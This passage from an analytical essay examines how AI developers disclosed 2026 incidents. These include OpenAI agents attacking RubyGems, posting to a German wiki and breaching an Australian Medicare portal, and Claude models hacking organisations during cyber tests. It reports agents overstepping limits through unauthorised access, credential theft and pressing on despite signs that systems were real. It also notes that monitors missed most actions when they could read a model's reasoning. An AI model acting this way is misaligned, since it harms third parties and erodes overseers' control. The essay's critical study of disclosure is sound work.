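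OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that both Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for a copy. That complaint is fair, but OpenAI had apparently already studied the episode. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, citing the Reuters story, reports that OpenAI said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and relied on its own analysis to dispute an outside expert's description of the activity as attempted hacking.

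Accounts of the alleged pressure on staff differ. In the passage Willison quotes, Reuters wrote that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity and "met resistance from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers", according to four people. Nolan summarizes the same story in stronger terms, writing that employees had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The New York Times piece alleges that OpenAI pressured employees to limit the investigation, and adds that OpenAI disputes this.

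Reuters' wording, as quoted, supports the claim that people at OpenAI resisted a wider investigation, but not that anyone was ordered to stay silent. OpenAI's spokesperson said, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." That denial doesn't address what executives did or why the company published nothing. The dispute is unresolved because the sources are anonymous and the denial is limited.

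Willison doubts there was a cover-up, because it would make no sense to hide the incident when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. This is a good reason to doubt an elaborate plan, but the posts had been public for about three months before anyone outside OpenAI is known to have connected them with the company, and that took a deliberate search.

### "Similar to the ones we'd shared"

OpenAI explained its decision on X on 5 September, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. OpenAI said that it usually treats misalignment as research, but that it had followed its security incident playbook and publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach because the misalignment there had affected its own security and that of third parties. It considered the wiki incident another case of the "early signs of agents using the internet in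 unintended ways" that it had seen before that breach and reported in three earlier publications. It conceded that its practices needed to expand, said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events, and promised a framework, which followed later that month.

The statement left out when OpenAI learned of the wiki. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that the company did not immediately answer a request for details about what it had known and why it had waited.

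OpenAI said it did not publish because the wiki was not a security incident and the company had already told the public about similar behaviour.

It is debatable whether this was a serious model incident in the sense defined above, because the harm was small. Anyone may edit DSEwiki, so posting there required no break-in, and nobody has reported that the agents took private data from it. The Next Web accepted that this difference from the Hugging Face case was real. However, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the activity a hacking attempt, and Ars Technica reported that the agents had exchanged possible ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. An outsider also spent part of June cleaning up after the agents. The incident would much more clearly be a "control incident" under the definition that US agencies adopted in October.

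The second claim is weaker. The three publications OpenAI cited included its research on monitoring the coding agents its staff use and its safety notes for the GPT-5.6 model. By calling the wiki incident "similar" to what it had shared, OpenAI implied that it had not shared the incident itself. The monitoring research covered a different set of agents and, according to the press account, consisted largely of totals. Nobody, including the moderator who was deleting the agents' pages, could have worked out from those totals that OpenAI's agents were filling DSEwiki.

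A reader who also followed OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face breach would have learned little more about the wiki incident. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) summarised the update of 28 July as finding no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, and took it to present the breach as an isolated event. That summary may be slightly too strong, because the same update mentioned "a few accounts accessed by other evaluations", a phrase the House members asked about. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August included a section on relevant activity before the breach, but both headings in that section concern Artifactory. OpenAI's position was that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report.

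Each omission has a plausible explanation on its own. The wiki incident differed too much from the Hugging Face breach to fit in the incident report, and earlier findings were similar enough that it didn't need a separate publication. As a result, OpenAI did not include it in the report or publish it separately.

Similarity to earlier incidents is also a poor reason not to disclose a new one. A tenth example adds little to the finding that agents sometimes misuse the internet, but it adds a good deal to outsiders' knowledge of how often this happens, and it matters to whoever runs the tenth website. Blumenthal's letter cites a remark, which Time attributed to an OpenAI employee, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This supports OpenAI's claim that the wiki incident looked familiar to its staff. It also suggests that staff are poorly placed to judge novelty,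 because people who see such incidents regularly will find each new one less remarkable, while the public has heard of none of them.

OpenAI also had little uncertainty to resolve. In the cost model set out earlier, the only reason to delay a claim is the chance that it is false. If OpenAI's staff shut the agents down on 22 June, they already knew the agents were OpenAI's, and a short notice saying so would have carried little risk of error. They might have needed longer to explain why the agents had gone to the wiki, but OpenAI could have published that explanation later.

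### RubyGems and the other sites

More discoveries followed within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new places where agents had gathered. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics. One researcher linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where agents' data requests, including one user's access key, had ended up in a public log. Outsiders made these links, and OpenAI's statement did not confirm them individually, saying only that agents "wrote to several internet sites".

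A more serious case involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it. The next day Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced a major attack and said the service had paused new sign-ups. He did not know who was behind the attack.

Four months later, on 11 September, three of the four wiki researchers published their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, CNA, 2026) reports that the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, and that the researchers could not tell whether the attempt succeeded. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement to the Wall Street Journal the same day, according to the article.

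OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Her statement describes the agents' goals but leaves out the malicious packages and the attempt to obtain credentials. RubyGems' users needed to know about the credentials more than the agents' goals. On 15 September, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) still described the matter as under investigation.

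The researchers say that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems. In the first case, nobody at OpenAI had classified the event, and a better disclosure policy would not have helped without better detection. In the second, OpenAI broke the rule it had described six days earlier, because an attack that forces another company to suspend sign-ups is plainly a security matter.

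The dates of the three incidents follow a pattern.

| Incident | Agents' first action | First public report by an outsider | OpenAI's acknowledgement | Days from first action to acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | 12 May (the attack); 11 September (the link to OpenAI) | 11 September | 123 |
| DSEwiki | 24 May | 4 September | 5 September | 104 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 21 July | 10 |

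OpenAI took longer than Manifold's 70-day median to acknowledge both earlier incidents, and someone else published first in all three cases. The Hugging Face breach was the only one in which OpenAI identified its own agents. Hugging Face also had a security team, while DSEwiki had a moderator who thought the posts were spam. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them publicly.

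### Classification as a decision about disclosure

OpenAI's statement describes two routes for an incident. If staff classify it as a security incident, they follow established steps: contain the problem, contact the affected party, and tell the public. If they classify it as misalignment, it becomes material for a future research publication, which has no due date and may omit it. An incident on the second route can therefore stay unpublished without anyone deciding to keep it secret. Whoever classifies the incident in effect decides whether a deadline applies, perhaps without thinking of that as a decision about disclosure.

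European deadlines similarly apply only to particular kinds of event, and The Next Web judged that an agent-filled wiki fits none of them cleanly.

Staff usually have to classify an event early, when they know least about it, and the label then affects how much more they learn. An event labelled a security incident gets responders, preserved logs and questions from other companies, while one labelled a research observation may get only one interested team. Evidence that the second event was more serious is then less likely to turn up, so the original label looks correct. The allegation about resistance to a wider investigation therefore matters even if nobody ordered anyone to keep quiet, because keeping the investigation narrow would also have helped to keep the wiki in the research category.

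When a company mistakenly files an incident as research, outsiders can't easily correct the mistake because there is no public account to contradict. If a company publishes a weak account of a breach, the victim can dispute it, as Hugging Face could have done. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, told NPR that the public was relying on developers to assess such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

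Developers have to sort events somehow, since OpenAI could not usefully issue a notice for every alert its monitoring raises. One possible test is whether an agent wrote to or changed somebody else's system without an instruction to do so, which is easier to check than whether an event feels like security or research. RubyGems, DSEwiki and Hugging Face all meet that test, and a developer can apply it from network records before it understands the agent's motive or the extent of the harm. The test would also catch trivial cases, such as the 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki, for which a message to the teacher and a line in a periodic list would probably be enough.

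The wiki incident also shows that one event can be classified differently for different audiences. Nolan reported that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report before 4 September, it had told a regulator about an incident that it was treating as unpublished research everywhere else, including in its reply to Congress. If it filed the report afterwards, the press and four outside researchers had told the public about the incident before OpenAI told the regulator.

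## Evaluation breaches shared by several developers and a contractor

OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic began the check on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's statement. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that some models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By 7 August, Meta and OpenAI had acknowledged similar incidents. All three developers linked these incidents to tests involving Irregular, a start-up that evaluates models for AI laboratories.

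In these tests, the developer held the transcripts of its model's actions, the contractor had built the environment meant to contain the model, and the victims had their own server records. No single organisation could give a full account, and each had some reason to emphasise another's part in the breach.

### Dates of discovery and disclosure

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions of Claude.

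Anthropic reported that it started the review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published that Thursday.

| Developer | When the model acted | When the developer found out | Public disclosure | What led to it |
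|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three incidents) | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 30 July | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI's statement |
| Anthropic (a fourth) | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Preparing transcripts for outside reviewers |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google | May 2026 | Unclear | About 19 September | A Wall Street Journal report |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents six days after finding them, but between 91 and 120 days after the earliest one occurred, which is longer than Manifold's 70-day median. The delay from occurrence to disclosure was at least 221 days for the fourth incident and at least 111 days for Google's. As with the Hugging Face breach, most of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed the incidents.

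Anthropic stopped its own tests on Thursday 23 July but did not tell Irregular until four days later. Tests for Irregular's other clients could have run over the weekend with an open connection if they had the same fault. There is no sign that this happened, but Anthropic could have warned Irregular about the connection on Thursday, before it knew whether any model had misused it.

### Whether one disclosure prompted the next

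Anthropic's statement that it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure is the only first-hand evidence that one of these events prompted another. Anthropic also encouraged other laboratories to conduct their own reviews.

Meta disclosed its incident six days after Anthropic's post, which may have prompted the disclosure. But Irregular had known since 27 July and was running its own investigation, so it may have alerted its clients directly. Google's disclosure came about seven weeks after Anthropic's appeal and followed a newspaper report, which is more likely than the appeal to have prompted it.

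The link between OpenAI and Anthropic is nevertheless a strong argument for public disclosure. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. They found out because OpenAI had published a statement about an incident that involved neither them nor Anthropic's models. A confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator might never have reached Anthropic. In deciding how soon to publish, a developer should therefore count undetected incidents at other companies among the harms of delay.

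### What Irregular did, and what it said

Anthropic described the open connection both as a "misconfiguration" and as the result of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The first description suggests that whoever set up the machines was at fault, and the second that both companies were. Anthropic said that neither company had known about the connection, that both could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that it would handle the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

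According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, OpenAI blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular for letting its agents onto the public internet. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a misconfiguration by its evaluator in a test of a Muse Spark model, but adds a caveat about the sourcing.

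Irregular said much less. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that, after Anthropic's post, Irregular wrote on X that addressing such risks would need "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". A week later, in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it said that what happened was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues".

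In Anthropic's cases, the first part of that statement matches the company's own account, since the models used a connection that was already open. The second part may reassure clients, but it omits when the fault began and whose job it was to check. Members of Congress had asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not addressed the question, and asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

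When a contractor says little about an incident, others define its role. ITPro incorrectly wrote that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. ITPro also noted that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but this does not show that Irregular ran the test Google later disclosed. Hugging Face had to correct similarly imprecise statements about third parties in its own account, and a small testing firm has more to lose from such errors than a large platform.

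### A tester that published first

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 rather than leaving this to Anthropic, the developer. The model was one of those in Anthropic's July disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later summarised the incident as a series of unauthorised actions by the model on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

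The institute could publish more easily than Irregular because its income does not come from the companies whose models it tests. But it still needs those companies to supply the models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Semafor did not link this to the August report, and Anthropic may have had other reasons. A tester that relies on voluntary access may still hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a developer.

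The August report also weakened Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents. Five days earlier, Anthropic had attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up, but the report described one of the same models misbehaving in a test without that fault. This gave Anthropic a reason to re-examine the model, though it did not disprove the explanation, because the tests differed in other ways.

### From 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

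Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to find those runs quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling complete records for METR, which had not asked about the missing transcripts. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

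Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. In the assessment it published on 9 September, Anthropic said the search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

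Anthropic already knew about all four incidents and ran the scan to check whether there were more. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, wrote incorrectly that finding the four had required the scan.

The large scan is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked another breach on the same scale, but it has two weaknesses. First, its conclusion covers only incidents of similar or worse severity, and Ghaffary reported in October, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that Anthropic had since found less severe cases. Second, an AI reviewer can too readily accept another model's justifications for its actions. A separate monitoring system that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. The large scan did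 catch that incident, which is somewhat reassuring.

A developer that publishes after a quick search should therefore describe its count as provisional and say which records it has searched. Casar had asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and complained that its reply of 24 August did not fully answer. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, so it may or may not have known about it when it replied.

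### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In its July post, Anthropic also said it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It explained that Claude had been told in the prompts that there was no internet access, so it had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for parts of the exercise.

On 9 September Anthropic abandoned this account. It now judged that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, in ways that favoured continuing. It also found that the models had been willing to risk harm to finish a task, and it classed both behaviours as misalignment. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were, and that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the early analysis.

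A version of the first explanation had also gone to Congress. On 10 August, 22 House members wrote to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The AI-safety campaigner Nathan Calvin later criticised the company for, among other things, a letter telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". He added that Anthropic had since backed away from this claim. The newsletter thezvi reproduces Calvin's list of criticisms and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled several matters better, including the letter.

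When Anthropic wrote that sentence is unclear, and the date affects how serious the mistake was. In a letter of 2 September, Casar quoted several passages from Anthropic's 24 August reply, but not this one, and demanded a fuller answer by 15 September. If the sentence comes from the August reply, Anthropic published a different view 16 days later, after doing more work. If it comes from a later reply, Anthropic told Congress something that its published assessment had already contradicted, which would be hard to excuse as haste.

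The sentence also refers only to "misaligned goals". That wording is defensible, because Anthropic still says it found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task. But ignoring the limits a developer intended is misalignment too, and a member of Congress would probably have understood the sentence to mean that nothing was wrong with the models.

### Why a cause is riskier to state early than a fact

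Anthropic's factual claims from July held up much better than its explanation. The company had said which models were involved, how many organisations they had entered and when it had notified them, all of which staff could check against a record. The few factual errors were easy to fix. On 3 August, Anthropic corrected the name of a test in its description of OpenAI's incident. It introduced a new error in its longer September assessment, where it wrote that a malicious software package had stayed online for about 90 minutes. The correct figure, given in the July post, was roughly an hour, and Anthropic corrected the assessment the next day.

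If Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, it would have behaved differently had it known they were real. Records can't establish this cause, so it has to be tested. Anthropic did this by restarting the models from points within the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

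In July Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and suggested, with caveats, that more advanced models might respond better. Re-running that model by the same method undermined this suggestion, because it carried on attacking in most cases. It may have stopped in the original run by chance.

A company that explains the cause of an incident also assigns responsibility for it, so it has an interest in the answer. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed a test environment that a contractor had built. By September, it had also found a fault in its own training. It had left some exercises that teach a model to accept failure out of the final version of Mythos 5, and it called this a mistake that had probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Anthropic maintains that the incidents would not have occurred without the open connection. But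 it was wrong to present the connection as the explanation instead of misalignment, because the incidents needed both.

Withdrawn explanations also continue to circulate. A day after Anthropic retracted its claim about Claude's beliefs, Stan's article reported on the document containing the retraction. The article still said that the environment had accidentally misled the model "and the model believed it".

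The cost model used for the Hugging Face breach also supports waiting to state a cause. As with naming a culprit, silence about a cause does victims little daily harm, so *d* is low, and investigation settles such claims slowly, so *k* is low too. With invented values of 0.1 for *d* and *k*, 0.5 for *p* and 100 for *E*, the best day to state a cause is about day 39. This would not justify withholding the facts that long, and some technical facts are urgent even though they sound like causes. For example, Irregular's other clients needed to know immediately that test machines had an internet connection, but they could wait to learn how Claude had interpreted it.

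### Private notice, embargo and deadline

For decades, organisations in software security have used *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* to agree on who publishes what, and when. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and both keep quiet while the maker prepares a fix. This agreed silence, called the *embargo*, ends when the fix is ready or when a deadline passes, so the maker can't postpone publication indefinitely.

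CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, though it can shorten or extend this in unusual cases. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has published guidance for flaws that affect many products at once. It advises the parties to work out who is affected, agree on how they will communicate, and prepare for an early leak. If there are many parties, or they do not trust one another, it recommends bringing in a neutral coordinator.

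Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 16 November 2026 Anthropic shortened the deadline for software makers to fix serious flaws found by its models from 90 days to 30. Less serious flaws get 45 days, and the change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. If a maker does not respond, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Its reason is that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It sets the same deadline for all flaws because it sees no reason why attackers would find serious ones faster than minor ones.

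Long embargoes among several parties are also fragile. Suppose each of four organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret each day. The chance that the embargo lasts *t* days is then 0.99^(4t), or about 75% for 7 days, 30% for 30 days and 3% for 90 days. Another model that might rediscover the flaw adds risk in the same way as a fifth organisation that might leak it.

These rules need adapting for serious model incidents. They cover flaws that an attacker might use later, but in a breach a model has already gained access. The closest rule is for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic allows seven days for these, a period it left unchanged in November. An embargo should cover only the details that would help another attacker. It is not a reason to delay telling a victim or to hide from the public that an incident took place.

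### How air-accident investigators control the story

When an aircraft crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the investigation as *parties*. They supply engineers, records and technical explanations. In return they agree not to release information from the investigation without the board's permission. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part.

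The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report of facts within about a month and determines the probable cause a year or more later. Parties may propose findings but do not take part in the board's decision. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company broke the board's rules by giving reporters unpublished details about a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight, and by speculating about the cause.

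Under such a system, neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have announced in July that a misconfiguration was to blame. Both would have given their records to an independent body, which would have published the dates, the models and the state of the network connection first. But the board depends on the technical knowledge of companies whose products it may have to fault. It also works slowly, and a victim whose passwords were stolen can't wait a month for a preliminary report.

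No public body has the NTSB's role for AI, so developers have to invite their own investigators. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks initially and can be extended. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including those from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. OpenAI's agreement with its reviewers was narrower, with fixed dates and seven questions. METR's access resembles what has been proposed for embedded evaluators, but an agreement with Anthropic cannot oblige Irregular to hand over its network logs, which a body with the NTSB's powers could demand.

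### A worked example with four parties

Suppose that on 1 June a developer discovers that its model has escaped from a test that a contractor was running. The model used an unknown flaw in a supplier's network software, entered a freight company's booking system and copied some passwords. The four organisations had not agreed on any rules in advance. A sensible arrangement could borrow deadlines from vulnerability disclosure and adopt the NTSB's practice of separating facts from causes.

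| Party | When it hears | What it needs | What it may publish | If it refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company (victim) | 1 June, first | Times of access and the passwords taken | Anything about its own systems, at any time | The developer publishes without naming it |
| Contractor | 1 June, within the hour | A request to stop tests and keep all logs | Facts about its test environment, from 4 June | The developer publishes its own facts and notes that the logs are missing |
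| Software supplier | 1 June, later that day | A private description of the flaw | The flaw, once a fix is ready | An outside coordinator publishes a warning on 8 June |
| Developer | Already knows | The other parties' records | A first notice by 4 June | The contractor warns the victim and the coordinator |

The developer should tell the freight company first because the company can change its passwords immediately, and they remain usable until it does. The developer should not wait for the contractor to confirm what happened, because a false alarm would waste only an afternoon of the freight company's time. It should tell the contractor next because the contractor may be running the same faulty environment for someone else, and routine deletion could destroy its logs.

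In a notice of a few sentences on 4 June, the developer states that its model gained unauthorised access to one outside organisation during a test, that the organisation knows about the access, and that a software flaw is being repaired. The developer does not explain in the notice why the model behaved as it did. Before publishing, it shows the contractor any sentence about the contractor's role and gives it a day to correct factual errors, but no veto.

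The embargo covers only the technical details of the flaw. It ends on 8 June, seven days after the supplier heard about the flaw, because a model has already exploited it. The supplier can end the embargo sooner by releasing a fix, and an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC, can end it sooner if the details leak or another attacker starts using them. Neither the developer nor the contractor can extend it, because both would benefit from a longer silence. The freight company never agreed to the embargo and is free to describe the attack on its own systems, though the others should ask it to leave out details of the flaw until 8 June.

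If the supplier ignores the report, the coordinator still publishes on 8 June, including advice on how users can protect themselves but no instructions for exploiting the flaw. If the freight company wants no publicity, the developer withholds the company's name and any identifying details, but still publishes the incident because other organisations may need to check their systems.

A refusal by the contractor causes more trouble, because the developer can't reconstruct the network's configuration from transcripts alone. The developer can publish what its model did but should leave the cause open. Developers could prevent most such disputes by requiring contractors to keep logs and share them with an independent investigator. They would have to make this a condition of the work before the first test, while the contractor still wants the business.

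The hardest case is a developer that refuses to tell anyone. The contractor may have signed a confidentiality agreement and may earn most of its income from a few AI companies, so it could lose its largest client if an employee called the freight company. The contract should state that confidentiality never prevents either side from warning a victim or reporting a flaw to a coordinator. The contractor could then warn the freight company on 1 June even if the developer objected. Otherwise, the freight company would probably have to detect the intrusion itself, which neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had done.

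## Incidents on government websites

In September and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to tell governments that their models had misused official websites. In the two best-documented cases, the affected agencies heard before the public did, as the freight company should in the example above. But a government agency is an unusual victim because its security staff need a warning, ministers would like to choose the day of any announcement, and citizens have a claim to know what happened on public systems.

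### Ninety-eight days in Australia

Services Australia, which administers Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, ran a website where researchers could look up aggregate health statistics. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia, the date some accounts give), an internal OpenAI model that was researching spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to the site and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

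Two months later, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws a timeline from them, which makes it possible to divide the 98 days into stages.

| Interval | Days | Who knew | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record, 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody | OpenAI had not yet reviewed its old training and test runs |
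| Record to notice, 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI | OpenAI wanted more facts |
| Notice to shutdown of the site, 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI and Services Australia | An inbox checked once a day, a weekend, technical checks |
| Shutdown to announcement, 15 to 24 September | 9 | OpenAI and a growing part of the government | Checking logs, briefing ministers |

OpenAI's security team recorded the incident on or before 12 August, so the second interval may have been slightly longer than 29 days and the first slightly shorter.

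Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the access during the first interval. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to search its earlier runs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later accepted that the access might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

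The 29-day delay is much harder to defend. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected parties. That can be a good reason to delay a public statement, because readers may miss a correction, but a private notice has one recipient, and the developer can telephone them if it turns out to be wrong. In the model used for the Hugging Face breach, *E*, the harm done by a false claim, is therefore small for a private notice. A false alarm would have taken up a few days of staff time at Services Australia. The daily harm from silence, *d*, is large, since anyone else could have got in the same way. With the earlier values of 2 for *d* and 0.5 for *p*, a 29-day wait makes sense only if a false private alarm would do at least 315 units of harm, more than three times the figure used for publicly accusing the wrong culprit.

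The notice was still inaccurate after the extra month. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in its public statement of 28 September, much of which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. By then officials had repeated the first version in a briefing for their minister. The error was serious because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. OpenAI could have avoided it by sending a two-sentence warning on 12 August, saying that a model had got in and that it was still working out what the model had taken.

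### An email signed "Best"

OpenAI sent the notice to an email address for public reports of security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing reports in the Guardian, says the notice was five paragraphs long and ended with "Best". It arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff opened it on Friday afternoon, began testing the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the site offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on Saturday, nine days after the email arrived.

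The agency was responsible for part of this delay. OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security team and supply evidence, and the email said that the model had read files on the server. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", which probably contributed to the slow response because the term suggests a flaw to fix rather than an intrusion that has already happened. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, first described it to colleagues as a potential vulnerability, and the agency rated the impact as low.

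The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI the day after it heard about the breach, so sending it a copy of the email on 10 September might have saved most of a week. OpenAI also had a much more senior contact. About a week before the email, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, although his security team had recorded it about three weeks earlier. In a later call with Albanese, Altman conceded that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

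### The agency's interest in silence

On 18 September, staff working for Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, read that OpenAI was disclosing incidents overseas and had set itself deadlines for doing so. They asked McDonald whether OpenAI would publish this one. He replied that he would ask the company to agree to make nothing public "without mutual agreement".

Such an arrangement would have been an embargo with no end date, in which either side could veto publication. Services Australia had a good reason to want time, since its staff were still checking logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI reported. But this gave it little reason to hide the breach, because an announcement could have said that the extent of the access was still under investigation. The site had been offline for three days, so an announcement could no longer have led an attacker to it.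 The same day's ministerial briefing noted the heavy media coverage of AI security, which suggests that officials were also thinking about how the news would look.

The Australian government, the victim of the breach, disclosed it before OpenAI did. Albanese announced it after his call with Altman, and four days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which contained an apology and a longer account.

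The government's account was also incomplete. Albanese mentioned three other sites that the agents might have used, and Marles said that those contacts appeared "entirely normal", with only public information involved. OpenAI's description was less reassuring. At the Victorian health department, its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and it was unclear how much of what they retrieved was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they had tried and failed to get past access controls. Readers can compare the two accounts and follow the growing list of sites because OpenAI named each agency and explained what had happened there. OpenAI named four agencies on 28 September, Information Age counted at least five affected sites a week later, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice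 about a sixth.

### The hearing and the review

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised, called OpenAI's response "not good enough", and said the company had learned it was better to tell people even when it had only partial information. OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

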